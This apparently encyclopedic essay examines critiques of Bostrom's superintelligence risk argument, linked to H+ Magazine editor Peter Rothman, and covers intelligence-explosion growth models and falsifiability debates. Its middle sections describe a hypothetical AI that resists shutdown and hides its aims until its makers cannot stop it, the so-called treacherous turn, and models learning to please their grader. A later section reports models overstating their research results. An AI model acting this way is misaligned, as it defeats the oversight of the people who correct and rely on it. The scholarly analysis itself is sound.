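# Peter Rothman's criticism of AI existential risk arguments in H+ Magazine

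## Rothman, H+ Magazine and the arguments under dispute

Peter Rothman edited H+ Magazine, a web magazine for transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to lengthen their lives and enhance their bodies and minds. In the magazine, he argued against the claim that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The best-known version of this claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had argued much the same for years. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

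Twelve web searches, by Rothman's name and by the magazine's, found no article by Rothman on AI, no biography and no published reply. The searches did not cover archived copies of the magazine's site, where the articles may well survive. Their titles, dates and exact claims are missing here, and the objections that follow come from other critics.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects objections to the idea of AI risk and answers them, but none of the 139 entries in its bibliography is by Rothman. The survey did not exclude informal sources. It cites many blog posts and an earlier H+ Magazine article, a 2012 piece by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Rothman's articles therefore probably had few readers among the people who later catalogued this debate, though this evidence is limited and indirect, and it has no bearing on whether his arguments were good.

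### A quarrel among transhumanists

According to Anarchivism's undated wiki entry *H+ (Magazine)*, H+ launched in 2008 as a quarterly and produced five issues through 2009, all as PDFs and one also in print. R. U. Sirius edited all five. Humanity+, a transhumanist non-profit, published the first issue, and the company Betterhumans published the other four. In 2010 the magazine went web-only, stopped producing complete issues and returned to Humanity+. Its later chief editors included Michael Anissimov, Rachel Haywire, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and then Rothman, whom the entry describes as the current editor.

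The contents page of the first issue of H+ Magazine (2008) lists pieces on an artificial hippocampus, a "neuroheadset", open-source robotics and "Engineering an End to Aging", which suggests that its readers expected technology to benefit them greatly.

Bostrom came from the same movement and helped to create the publisher of the magazine Rothman edited. He and the philosopher David Pearce founded Humanity+ in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, he was studying existential risks as early as 2001, and wrote then that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. On this view, the danger was partly that people would miss out on what transhumanists hoped for.

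*Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much larger public. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile, describes Bostrom's contribution as less a new idea than the application of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. Admirers compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the academic journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

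Inside the movement the reception was more mixed. An essay from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat. De Garis's piece in H+ Magazine was titled "The Singhilarity Institute: My Falling Out With the Transhumanists", evidently a pun on MIRI's earlier name. Eray Özkural, another AI researcher, went further, labelling the whole field "AI eschatology" and attributing it to a Luddite bias. That charge is odd when applied to Bostrom, a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, who wanted the technology but thought that people might lose everything by building it carelessly. Critics inside the movement could also want the technology without accepting his view of the danger, so neither side can be dismissed as simply hostile to technology.

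### MIRI in 2014 and since

MIRI used to be called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and then just the Singularity Institute. *LessWrong*, an encyclopedia article about the community blog of that name, gives both earlier names and describes the blog as based on the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI research fellow. Many of the blog's members shared his interest in transhumanism, and much of the argument about MIRI took place there.

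In 2014 MIRI did mathematical research and also tried to persuade people that the problem was real. The research was abstract because nobody had a superintelligence to experiment on. MIRI's staff asked, for instance, how an agent could justify trusting a more capable successor, and how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet had time to work out. They also studied corrigibility, which means that a system lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because a system pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of it after a shutdown, so the goal itself creates an incentive to resist that the designers have to remove.

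The outreach was easier to see. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a blog post defending the institute against a critic, lists outreach first among MIRI's achievements. The post credits MIRI with attention, and sometimes endorsements, from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, among others. The post is sympathetic to MIRI, and famous supporters are evidence of reach, not of sound arguments. Whether the work deserved donors' money was a separate dispute.

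In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Bostrom's argument

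The argument of *Superintelligence* is more hedged than its reputation suggests. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on a website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the conclusion is that an explosion to machine superintelligence is a serious possibility, and that the extinction of human civilization is a plausible default outcome of one. Neither half is a prediction. In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

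1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It may arrive quickly once machines reach roughly human ability.
3. Its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, need not be humane.
4. Most final goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and to resist shutdown.
5. So, unless people take effective precautions, the default outcome may be catastrophe.

Bostrom supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, and that hardware could far outperform the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at billions of cycles a second. Some critics reject even this premise, including Ragnar Fjelland in his 2020 article *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. Progress since 2014 has made that position much harder to defend, and the first premise is now the least doubtful of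 the five.

The second premise concerns how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. That is the time people would have to notice a problem and respond. Readers often confuse this premise with a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, but Bostrom could be wrong about that date by decades and the argument would still stand. He considers slow transitions lasting decades, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting days or less, and uses a simple growth equation to argue that a slow one is unlikely.

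The five-step outline also leaves out a premise, labelled "Superpower" on the Karlsruhe map. It states that a seed superintelligence would be clever enough, and physically able, to take control of everything on the planet, people included. Without it, the other premises establish only that there would be a clever machine with unpleasant aims. Bostrom supports the premise by listing skills, such as strategy, hacking, persuasion and technological research, each of which a superintelligence could use to gain the others.

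The blogger Curtis Yarvin argued in 2021 that a machine at the end of a USB cable cannot use the tricks a human slave might use to escape. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* argues that Yarvin underestimates manipulation, since a system that can talk to people can get them to act for it. That seems right, and Yarvin's objection is weaker now that developers routinely give AI systems access to the internet and to other software.

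The philosopher Magnus Vinding made a better objection in a long critique published in 2018. He thinks it highly unlikely that one machine could become more powerful than all of human civilization, including the machines people already use. The survey replies that a machine would lack human limits such as fatigue. But that compares the machine with one person, while Vinding compared it with everybody and their computers. To answer him, a defender of Bostrom has to argue that one system, or several cooperating systems, would pull far ahead of all the rest. That depends on the second premise, so the argument relies heavily on speed.

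### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom supports the third premise with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who takes the word to include wisdom or moral insight will find the thesis absurd, but their disagreement is about the definition. A system could be superb at planning and have no final goal except making more paperclips. In the famous example, an AI given the job of increasing a paperclip factory's output improves itself, then turns everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them.

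Goertzel criticized the paperclip example in a 2015 essay on Bostrom's book, the closest thing on record to a criticism from someone in Rothman's position. According to the survey's summary, Goertzel regards paperclip-making as a "stupid goal" that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's, might reject if its makers had built it to be cooperative. He expects such a system to form its goals through continuing contact with people, and thinks developers should nudge it in the right direction as it grows.

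Goertzel's objection does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom can grant that a mind that drops stupid goals as it matures is also possible. But the objection does weaken the step from premise three to premise five. "Its goals need not be humane" does not imply "its goals will probably be inhumane", and the word "default" in the conclusion requires something close to the second statement. Bostrom tries to fill this gap by arguing that a programmer in a hurry will install a simple goal, since counting paperclips is easy to code and nobody knows how to code human flourishing.

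The survey illustrates Bostrom's concern with an example from Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who argue that people, not machines, are responsible for what AI does. A robot dog that can gallop and has the goal of saving battery power injures a child. Johnson and Verdicchio say its designers should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. The survey replies that recognizing this after the injury is too late. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the designers are to blame, and the survey is right that the designers still failed to foresee the harm. A machine without malice can be dangerous if its goals leave out one thing people care about, although the designers of a robot dog get a second try.

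The difficulty argument needs restating for current systems. Bostrom had in mind programmers who type a goal into a machine. Developers today mostly train a system on examples and rewards, and it picks up its dispositions from that training, which includes much of what people have written about right and wrong. This looks somewhat more like the upbringing that Goertzel described, but it also leaves developers less sure of what they have instilled, because no line of code states the goal. The orthogonality thesis alone is not enough to determine which of these considerations is stronger.

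### Instrumental convergence

The fourth premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable, and gaining better technology and more resources. The same reasoning applies to each. A machine can't make paperclips or cure cancer after people switch it off, so whichever goal it has, it needs only to recognize that shutdown would hinder that goal to have a reason to avoid it, even without a survival instinct.

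Before Bostrom, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in his paper *The Basic AI Drives*. *No Basic AI Drives*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2011 under the pseudonym XiXiDu, objected that an AI would have no incentive to improve itself unless someone had given it that desire. The survey responds with Omohundro's argument that a system will want whatever improvements help it reach its goal, and that even one with a built-in revulsion to self-improvement might look for ways to get the benefits without triggering the revulsion.

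Omohundro's answer works for a system that pursues a goal relentlessly and considers every available means. In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether an advanced AI must be such a system. According to a common argument, any powerful agent will look coherent to humans, because it would find and fix any incoherence they could spot, and a coherent agent must act as if it were maximizing some quantity. Shah replied that not all behaviour is goal-directed, and that most of these arguments start by assuming the agent has goals and then conclude that it is a maximizer.

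The survey responds that developers currently build AI systems to have goals and have little reason to stop. This reply is sensible, but it narrows instrumental convergence from a claim about nearly all intelligent agents to one about the agents that companies choose to build. Those companies do want systems that complete long tasks, so the narrower claim may be all that Bostrom needs. However, the strength of the premise then depends on design choices. A system that handles one limited request and then stops has much less use for extra resources than one with an open-ended aim.

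### Why catastrophe would be the default

If the other premises hold, the fifth follows fairly directly. A superintelligence with the upper hand would use the planet's resources for its own purposes, and people need those resources to live. It would not have to hate anyone. IEET's essay, though critical of Bostrom, is right that the machine would be ruthless only because humans put obstacles in its way, unlike the robots that deliberately revolt in science fiction. The machine would not have to be conscious either, though some of the sceptics in the survey suppose it would, since a chess program can beat its opponent without feeling anything.

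"Default" means the outcome in the absence of effective precautions, and a large part of *Superintelligence* discusses what those precautions might be. The most natural precaution is testing. The survey cites Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who could not take the horror stories seriously because he thought nobody would put such systems into wide use before testing them thoroughly. According to the survey, however, many faults show up only once a product is in use, as with self-driving cars.

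Bostrom has a more troubling answer, the "treacherous turn". Suppose a system has goals its makers would dislike, and is clever enough to know this. While it is weak, its best plan is to behave well, pass the tests and wait, because its makers would alter it or switch it off if it behaved badly. It changes course only when they can no longer stop it. A safe system and a dangerous one that understands its position would therefore both behave well in the laboratory. This warning against relying on behavioural tests alone is hard to fault. But if good behaviour cannot count as evidence against the theory, Bostrom's defenders should explain to their critics what could.

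## Objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion

Bostrom's argument relies on speed, which he expects to come from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky credits the idea to I. J. Good, who argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a still smarter one, until machines were far more intelligent than people.

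Rothman's view of an intelligence explosion is still unknown. The one piece of his writing found is an excerpt from *Editor's Blog Review*, his H+ Magazine review of James D. Miller's book *Singularity Rising*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Rothman traced Miller's views to MIRI, Yudkowsky's followers and LessWrong, and called the book a must for transhumanists who want a rational and scientific approach. He might prefer that many people start with Miller rather than the futurist Ray Kurzweil, though he warned that critics of this "rationalist school of thought" would find parts of the book difficult. The excerpt contains no objection to rapid self-improvement, and no reply to Rothman on the subject has been found.

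### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom's equation is short:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is Bostrom's term for the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into more intelligence. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power depends on how intelligent the AI already is, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next.

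How fast it then goes depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that optimization power is proportional to intelligence, *I*, that *I* starts at 1 (roughly human level), and that the rate constant is 1 per year. Three assumptions about recalcitrance give three very different futures:

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Solution | *I* after 3 years | Time to reach *I* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | *I* = e^*t* | about 20 | 3 years |
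| Falls as 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | *I* = 1/(1 − *t*) | no value: diverges at 1 year | about 11 months |
| Rises as *I*² | d*I*/d*t* = 1/*I* | *I* = √(1 + 2*t*) | about 2.6 | about 200 years |

In all three cases the AI improves itself, and a smarter AI puts more effort into the next improvement. If recalcitrance rises steeply, intelligence still grows slowly. So "AI will improve AI" does not imply an explosion, and the equation can't settle the dispute because both sides can use it to express their view. Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is much the same question of how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

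No real quantity becomes infinite after a year, so the formula must stop applying at some point, though we can't tell from the formula where. Intelligence could still rise far above human level before it levels off. Some people have nonetheless treated the impossibility of infinite growth as a refutation. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an earlier survey of objections to AI risk, reprints a remark from Stuart Russell's collection of bad arguments that concern about superintelligence is overblown because no physical quantity, including intelligence, can be infinite.

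*Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) quotes a vivid version of the diverging case from the opening of "Staring into the Singularity", an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996 and has since partly repudiated. In the essay, computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs running on those computers do the research, it doubles every two years of the AIs' subjective time, which speeds up with each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. Yudkowsky's figures put that point in 2021. The weak point in the reasoning is the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. The missed date is only weak evidence against the reasoning, because it depended on when machines would match the human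 brain.

### Are improvements getting harder to find?

Bostrom gives several examples of how recalcitrance might be low around human level. A single missing insight might hold AI back for years, and finding it could then take a system from below human level to far above it in one step. A system that can read as well as a person could quickly read a whole library. A project with a working program could run it on much more hardware once it had the money.

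The philosopher David Thorstad argues that examples like these do not support the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Growth would have to continue through many rounds of self-improvement, so an example of one easy gain is not enough. An AI can learn what is in the library only once, and a project that has bought all the available computers has to wait for manufacturers to make more. Bostrom describes how a missing insight could produce a leap but does not give a reason to expect one.

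Thorstad also gives reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many parts is limited by the part that is hardest to improve, and physical resources run out. On many tasks, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in performance.

Others made similar objections earlier. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a LessWrong post, criticizes people who fear an explosion for treating intelligence as a black box, "a cornucopia that can sprout an abundance of novelty". In Bostrom's terms, they assume that recalcitrance stays low without examining what is left to discover. Sebastian Benthall's 2017 paper *Don't Fear the Reaper* argues more specifically that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself, because prediction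 also depends on data, and self-modification can't supply data the agent hasn't collected.

The replies below were not written to Thorstad, but they bear directly on his case. His point about ideas is true but weaker than it looks. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about 21 times over the period they studied, so each doubling needed only about 15% more work than the one before. If the researchers were AIs whose speed doubled each time, each doubling would take about 57% as long as the one before, and the intervals would add up to about 4.7 years instead of the 4 in Yudkowsky's arithmetic. The acceleration would stop only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last.

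This calculation favors Bostrom's argument because it treats thinking as the only input to research and assumes that faster chips speed up thinking proportionally. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and performance challenge those assumptions, and they are the stronger part of his case. Chip designers also need factories, and AI researchers need experiments, which use scarce computers and take time to run. If a tenth of research time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast thinking makes research only ten times faster. If half the time is spent waiting, research becomes at most twice as fast.

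The writer Kevin Kelly made the same point when he objected that intelligence is only one factor in progress. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made roughly the same point when he wrote that speed alone does not increase intelligence. *AI Risk Skepticism* lists both remarks among objections it may analyse in future work, which is a pity, because they are much better than most of the objections it answers.

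A defender of Bostrom can argue that a clever system would choose its experiments better and need fewer of them, and that many software improvements need no new factory. Both points are plausible, but nobody knows how much difference they would make. Even if bottlenecks limited the speed-up to tenfold, ten years of progress would fit into one. Such bottlenecks make a transition lasting days very unlikely, but they allow one lasting months or a few years, which Bostrom counts as moderate and which would still give governments little time to react.

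Kelly also rejects the equation's left-hand side. He argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If that were right, there would be no *I* to put in the formula. The best answer is in the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity, which Goertzel summarizes. Chalmers grants that "intelligence" may well be a collection of different abilities, but argues that an explosion requires only that technology can repeatedly improve some important ones. Here the important ability is AI research itself, and a system could speed up its own development while lacking other abilities, such as humor. Kelly's objection does make the numbers in the table hard to interpret, though, since nobody can say what twenty times human intelligence would be.

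### A transhumanist who accepts the speed

Goertzel, Rothman's predecessor at H+ Magazine, was trying to build artificial general intelligence. In his review, he criticizes Bostrom at length and often with exasperation, but he agrees with Bostrom about the speed of an intelligence explosion.

Goertzel expected faster progress than Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity, a transformation of the world by technology, in 2045. Goertzel thought the gap would be significantly less than those 16 years, and agreed with Bostrom that it would be years rather than decades. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had argued that the Singularity was far off. Goertzel criticized sceptics like him for overlooking that science can advance step by step for a long time before a breakthrough takes most of a field in a new direction. He also saw no limit to intelligence just above the human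 level, because he thought physics allows arrangements of matter far more intelligent than human brains.

Goertzel disputes the predicted consequences of an intelligence explosion. He divides Bostrom and Yudkowsky's position into six claims and tends to agree with the first four: that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, that people could hardly predict its course, and that a human-level system free to modify itself would probably drift from its original goals. He partly accepts the fifth, that such a system would end up with goals that have little in common with human values. He mostly rejects the sixth, that this would quite likely cause human extinction.

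Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff, nobody notices anything unusual before "the game is already lost". Goertzel asked what game this was, and why a fast takeoff had to be a defeat. He argued that a system that developed just as quickly might help people enormously, or leave for somewhere else and ignore them. He is right that the passage assumes its conclusion. The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine its outcome, so Bostrom still needs a reason to expect a bad one.

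Goertzel also argues that explosive growth is incompatible with a fixed goal. A child develops by becoming interested in new things, and he thinks an AI built to maximize its original goal forever would not develop this way. In a contest between AI systems, he would also bet against those that insist on preserving themselves and their goals, because a system that doesn't care what its successor is like has more freedom to build a powerful one. If he is right, the paperclip maximizer would lose, and I. J. Good's chain of successors would continue, but with changing goals.

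Changing goals would be a real problem for the paperclip scenario but much less of one for the general worry about AI. New goals would not necessarily be kinder, and a contest that rewards whatever builds the most powerful successor selects for power. Goertzel doubted that such a contest was likely. As an alternative, he discussed a "global brain", a network of people and AI programs that becomes superintelligent as a whole. This would be an intelligence explosion that included people, at least at first.

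In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, also directs much of his criticism at claims other than the intelligence explosion. He summarizes Bostrom as expecting an "almost omnipotent" superintelligence fairly soon after human-level AI, and finds several flaws in the analysis. He singles out Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour would be especially hard to implement. A critic can thus reject Bostrom's conclusion without showing that an intelligence explosion won't happen, which looks harder to show now than it did in 2014.

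### What the 2026 evidence shows about speed

For years the argument about recalcitrance had to rely on analogies with chips, brains and economies. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published a more direct estimate based on internal data from Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research.

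So the feedback loop exists, and sceptics who doubted that AI could contribute much to its own improvement were wrong. The finding is also evidence against the most pessimistic row of the table, in which progress slows from the start. That evidence is not decisive, because a company that adds staff and computers can speed up even while its problems get harder.

One doubling of the pace is not enough to distinguish the other two rows. With constant recalcitrance and the rate constant used above, the pace doubles about every eight months, indefinitely. With recalcitrance falling as 1/*I*, it doubles after three and a half months, then after another two and a half, then in under two. METR would need to measure the intervals between several doublings. It would also need a way to convert scores on well-specified tasks into Bostrom's *I*, and nobody has one. Outsiders also can't check much of the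 reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

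METR's finding is limited to "well-specified" work, but much of research consists of working out what to try. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a problem for any lab that wants to build on the models' work.

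Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are poor evidence about their ability to invent methods, but their results suggest that they had difficulty turning a known idea into a working method. In an earlier study, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

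These findings are more compatible than they may seem. A lab would double its pace if AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed. This is roughly what happens if agents write code and run experiments while people decide which experiments are worth running. The work left to people is Thorstad's bottleneck, and it would hold the speed-up near two until AI takes over some of it. But Epoch AI tested a handful of models on one invention, and a score of 15% in one month doesn't show how fast scores are rising, so the next generation could reach 20% or 100%.

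Forecasters disagree about this. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so their forecast shares the weakness of METR's finding in that it extrapolates from the first sign of acceleration. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

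## Whether the risk claims can be tested and justify research funding

Rothman's views on evidence and research funding are missing too, so the objections below belong only to the writers who made them.

People who call the risk claims unscientific may mean that no observation supports the claims, that no observation could refute them, or that anyone who makes them has to prove them. The second complaint is that the claims are unfalsifiable, and the philosopher Karl Popper treated falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. Critics often make all three complaints at once, but they can't easily hold both that the evidence counts against the claims and that no evidence could count against them.

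### Evidence for the claims

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that, sixty years after Good and more than a decade after Bostrom, none of the phenomena that an intelligence explosion requires has appeared. It lists recursive self-improvement and strategic misalignment as missing, while job losses and concentrated power are already here. If a theory predicts that people should have seen something by now and they haven't, the theory has become less likely. The paper is therefore right to reject the reply, often made by defenders, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

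How much a decade without warning signs should lower confidence in Bostrom's theory depends on what the theory predicted. If someone in 2014 gave the theory a 10% chance, and it implied a 90% chance of clear signs by 2025 while its rivals implied none, a decade without signs cuts the 10% to about 1%. If the theory implied only a 10% chance of signs by then, the 10% falls to about 9%. Bostrom expected the feedback to take off only once machines did most of the work of improving themselves, and his argument sets no date for that, so the quiet decade is weak evidence against him. The quiet period also ended soon after the paper appeared, when METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

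Wilks (2017), in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, called superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" closer to science fiction than to AI. He saw no reason to expect the civilization-ending harm that Bostrom "so confidently predicts". Bostrom's conclusion was more cautious than Wilks suggested, but Wilks had a point about the evidence, because in 2017 almost all the support for Bostrom's claims about machine goals came from reasoning about what an ideal agent would do.

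Researchers can now run experiments on those goals. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. One worry is that a model learns to pursue the score itself. This is hard to check by watching the model, because a model whose goal is a high score will mostly do the same things as one whose goal is to help people.

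An experiment could tell them apart by making the two aims conflict. Researchers could take versions of one model from successive stages of its training, teach each version that its grader wants one thing and its users another, and then see whose wishes it follows.

If later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, the most likely explanation would be that training had taught the model to please its grader. If they sided more with users, that would be evidence against the worry. Either way, testing one model would not show how common the tendency was in others.

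It also would not test whether a superintelligence would cause extinction. A model can side with its grader without having a long-term plan, wanting more resources or resisting shutdown. Reaching Bostrom's conclusion would require showing that the preference for the grader survives safety training, that it grows into a goal the system pursues outside its training, and that the system could overpower everyone who objected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes evidence that a mechanism exists from evidence that it can cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Even severe disruption would not establish the latter, since people might contain the damage or recover from it. Evidence that a model sided with its grader would therefore make Bostrom's premise about goals more credible, but not his premise about power.

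### Could anything refute them?

In *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a LessWrong user named Hickey argued that the case for AI existential risk can't be falsified. Hickey had read Bostrom's book and found a list of alternative routes to extinction rather than a single line of argument. In Hickey's view, a critic who rules out one route still faces another, so no amount of contrary evidence is ever enough.

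Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) open *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with a similar complaint. They write that they want to engage with their critics, but that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and their critics tell them this will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in whether those critics are right, but so do people whose careers depend on the risk being real.

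Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, made nearly the opposite complaint. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes his objection that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which could fail and prevent the apocalypse. Both descriptions can be accurate, since there may be several routes to disaster, each with several steps. Five steps with an 80% chance each have about a 33% chance of all happening, while ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one ends in disaster.

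However, Bostrom's routes to catastrophe are not independent, which is the best answer to the hydra objection. Nearly all of them require a superintelligence with bad goals and the power to act on them. A critic could therefore refute most of them at once with strong evidence that training reliably produces good goals, or that no system could outgrow everyone else's.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027", told Hickey that every sentence of the charge was false. He recommended Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI to anyone who wants the case as a single chain of premises. He also argued that evidence could change the minds of people like Bostrom even if no single observation could refute them. Lukas Gloor, whom Kokotajlo cites, had similarly argued that most evidence makes a theory somewhat more or less likely without settling the matter. Experts could agree beforehand on what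 they would expect to see if Bostrom were wrong.

Kokotajlo then conceded that *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. In that sense, he wrote, it was "weakly unfalsifiable", like almost every book about almost everything. The only such prediction he could recall, without the book at hand to check, was that interest in AI would keep growing instead of collapsing into another "AI winter". Many people who expected AI to be harmless also expected interest in it to keep growing, so the prediction couldn't distinguish Bostrom's theory from theirs.

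The essay by Barnett and colleagues drew a different kind of reply when a reader reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated critics who insist that only empirical evidence counts. Another argued that many of the risk arguments have to be logical because there are good reasons to think the relevant behaviours won't appear, or will be trivial to counter. These replies are weaker than Kokotajlo's because Bostrom's premises are about what machines will be like. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from those premises, but people can only learn whether the premises are true by observing machines.

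The treacherous turn, in which a dangerous system behaves well until it is too late, would prevent such tests only for systems clever enough to understand their position and hide their aims. Weaker systems with the same tendencies should reveal them in experiments like the one with the grader. If researchers repeatedly found that more training made models focus less on their graders and more on their users, Bostrom's defenders ought to lower their estimates of the risk. They could say now how much they would lower them, but few have.

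The demand for early predictions applies most strongly to people who are almost certain of disaster. Someone who says 10% can admit to not knowing the details, but if a theory of intelligence justifies saying 99%, people should be able to use it to predict something surprising before the end. In the comments on *miri 2024 communications strategy*, MIRI's defenders replied that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, people can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, will beat them even though they can't predict its moves. A critic in the same thread agreed that such predictions sometimes work, as with chemicals that settle into equilibrium after a reaction, but only because there is strong evidence that they do. The critic is right, since people trust Stockfish to win because it has won so many games and because the rules of chess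 make one player's win the other's loss. Superintelligence has no comparable record, and people disagree about whether it would be playing against humanity at all.

### The burden of proof

Many critics say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists this principle among the premises of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's reasoning, along with the premise that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation. Andreessen also says the risk arguments are contradictory because they describe an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.

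The orthogonality thesis resolves the alleged contradiction. A system could correctly infer what its makers meant and still pursue a different goal because of how they trained it.

The principle about extraordinary claims is harder to dismiss, but a critic has to explain why the claim is extraordinary. Geist (2015) gave a reason in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, writing that AI researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much evidence of intelligence at all (reproduced in Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*). That was a fair reason in 2015, but it no longer holds. Geist also agreed with Bostrom that it was time to take AI's ethical and policy implications seriously, so even then he didn't treat a lack of proof as grounds for doing nothing.

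In 2017 Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg, answered this whole style of argument, which he called "vulgopopperianism", a vulgar use of Popper. Popper's standard example compares "all swans are white" with "at least one swan is not white". There is a real asymmetry between these claims, because a single black swan refutes the first, while no number of white swans can prove it. A vulgopopperian, in Häggström's sense, finds an asymmetry like this between any two hypotheses, always puts the burden of proof on the one he dislikes, and assumes the other is true until that one is proved.

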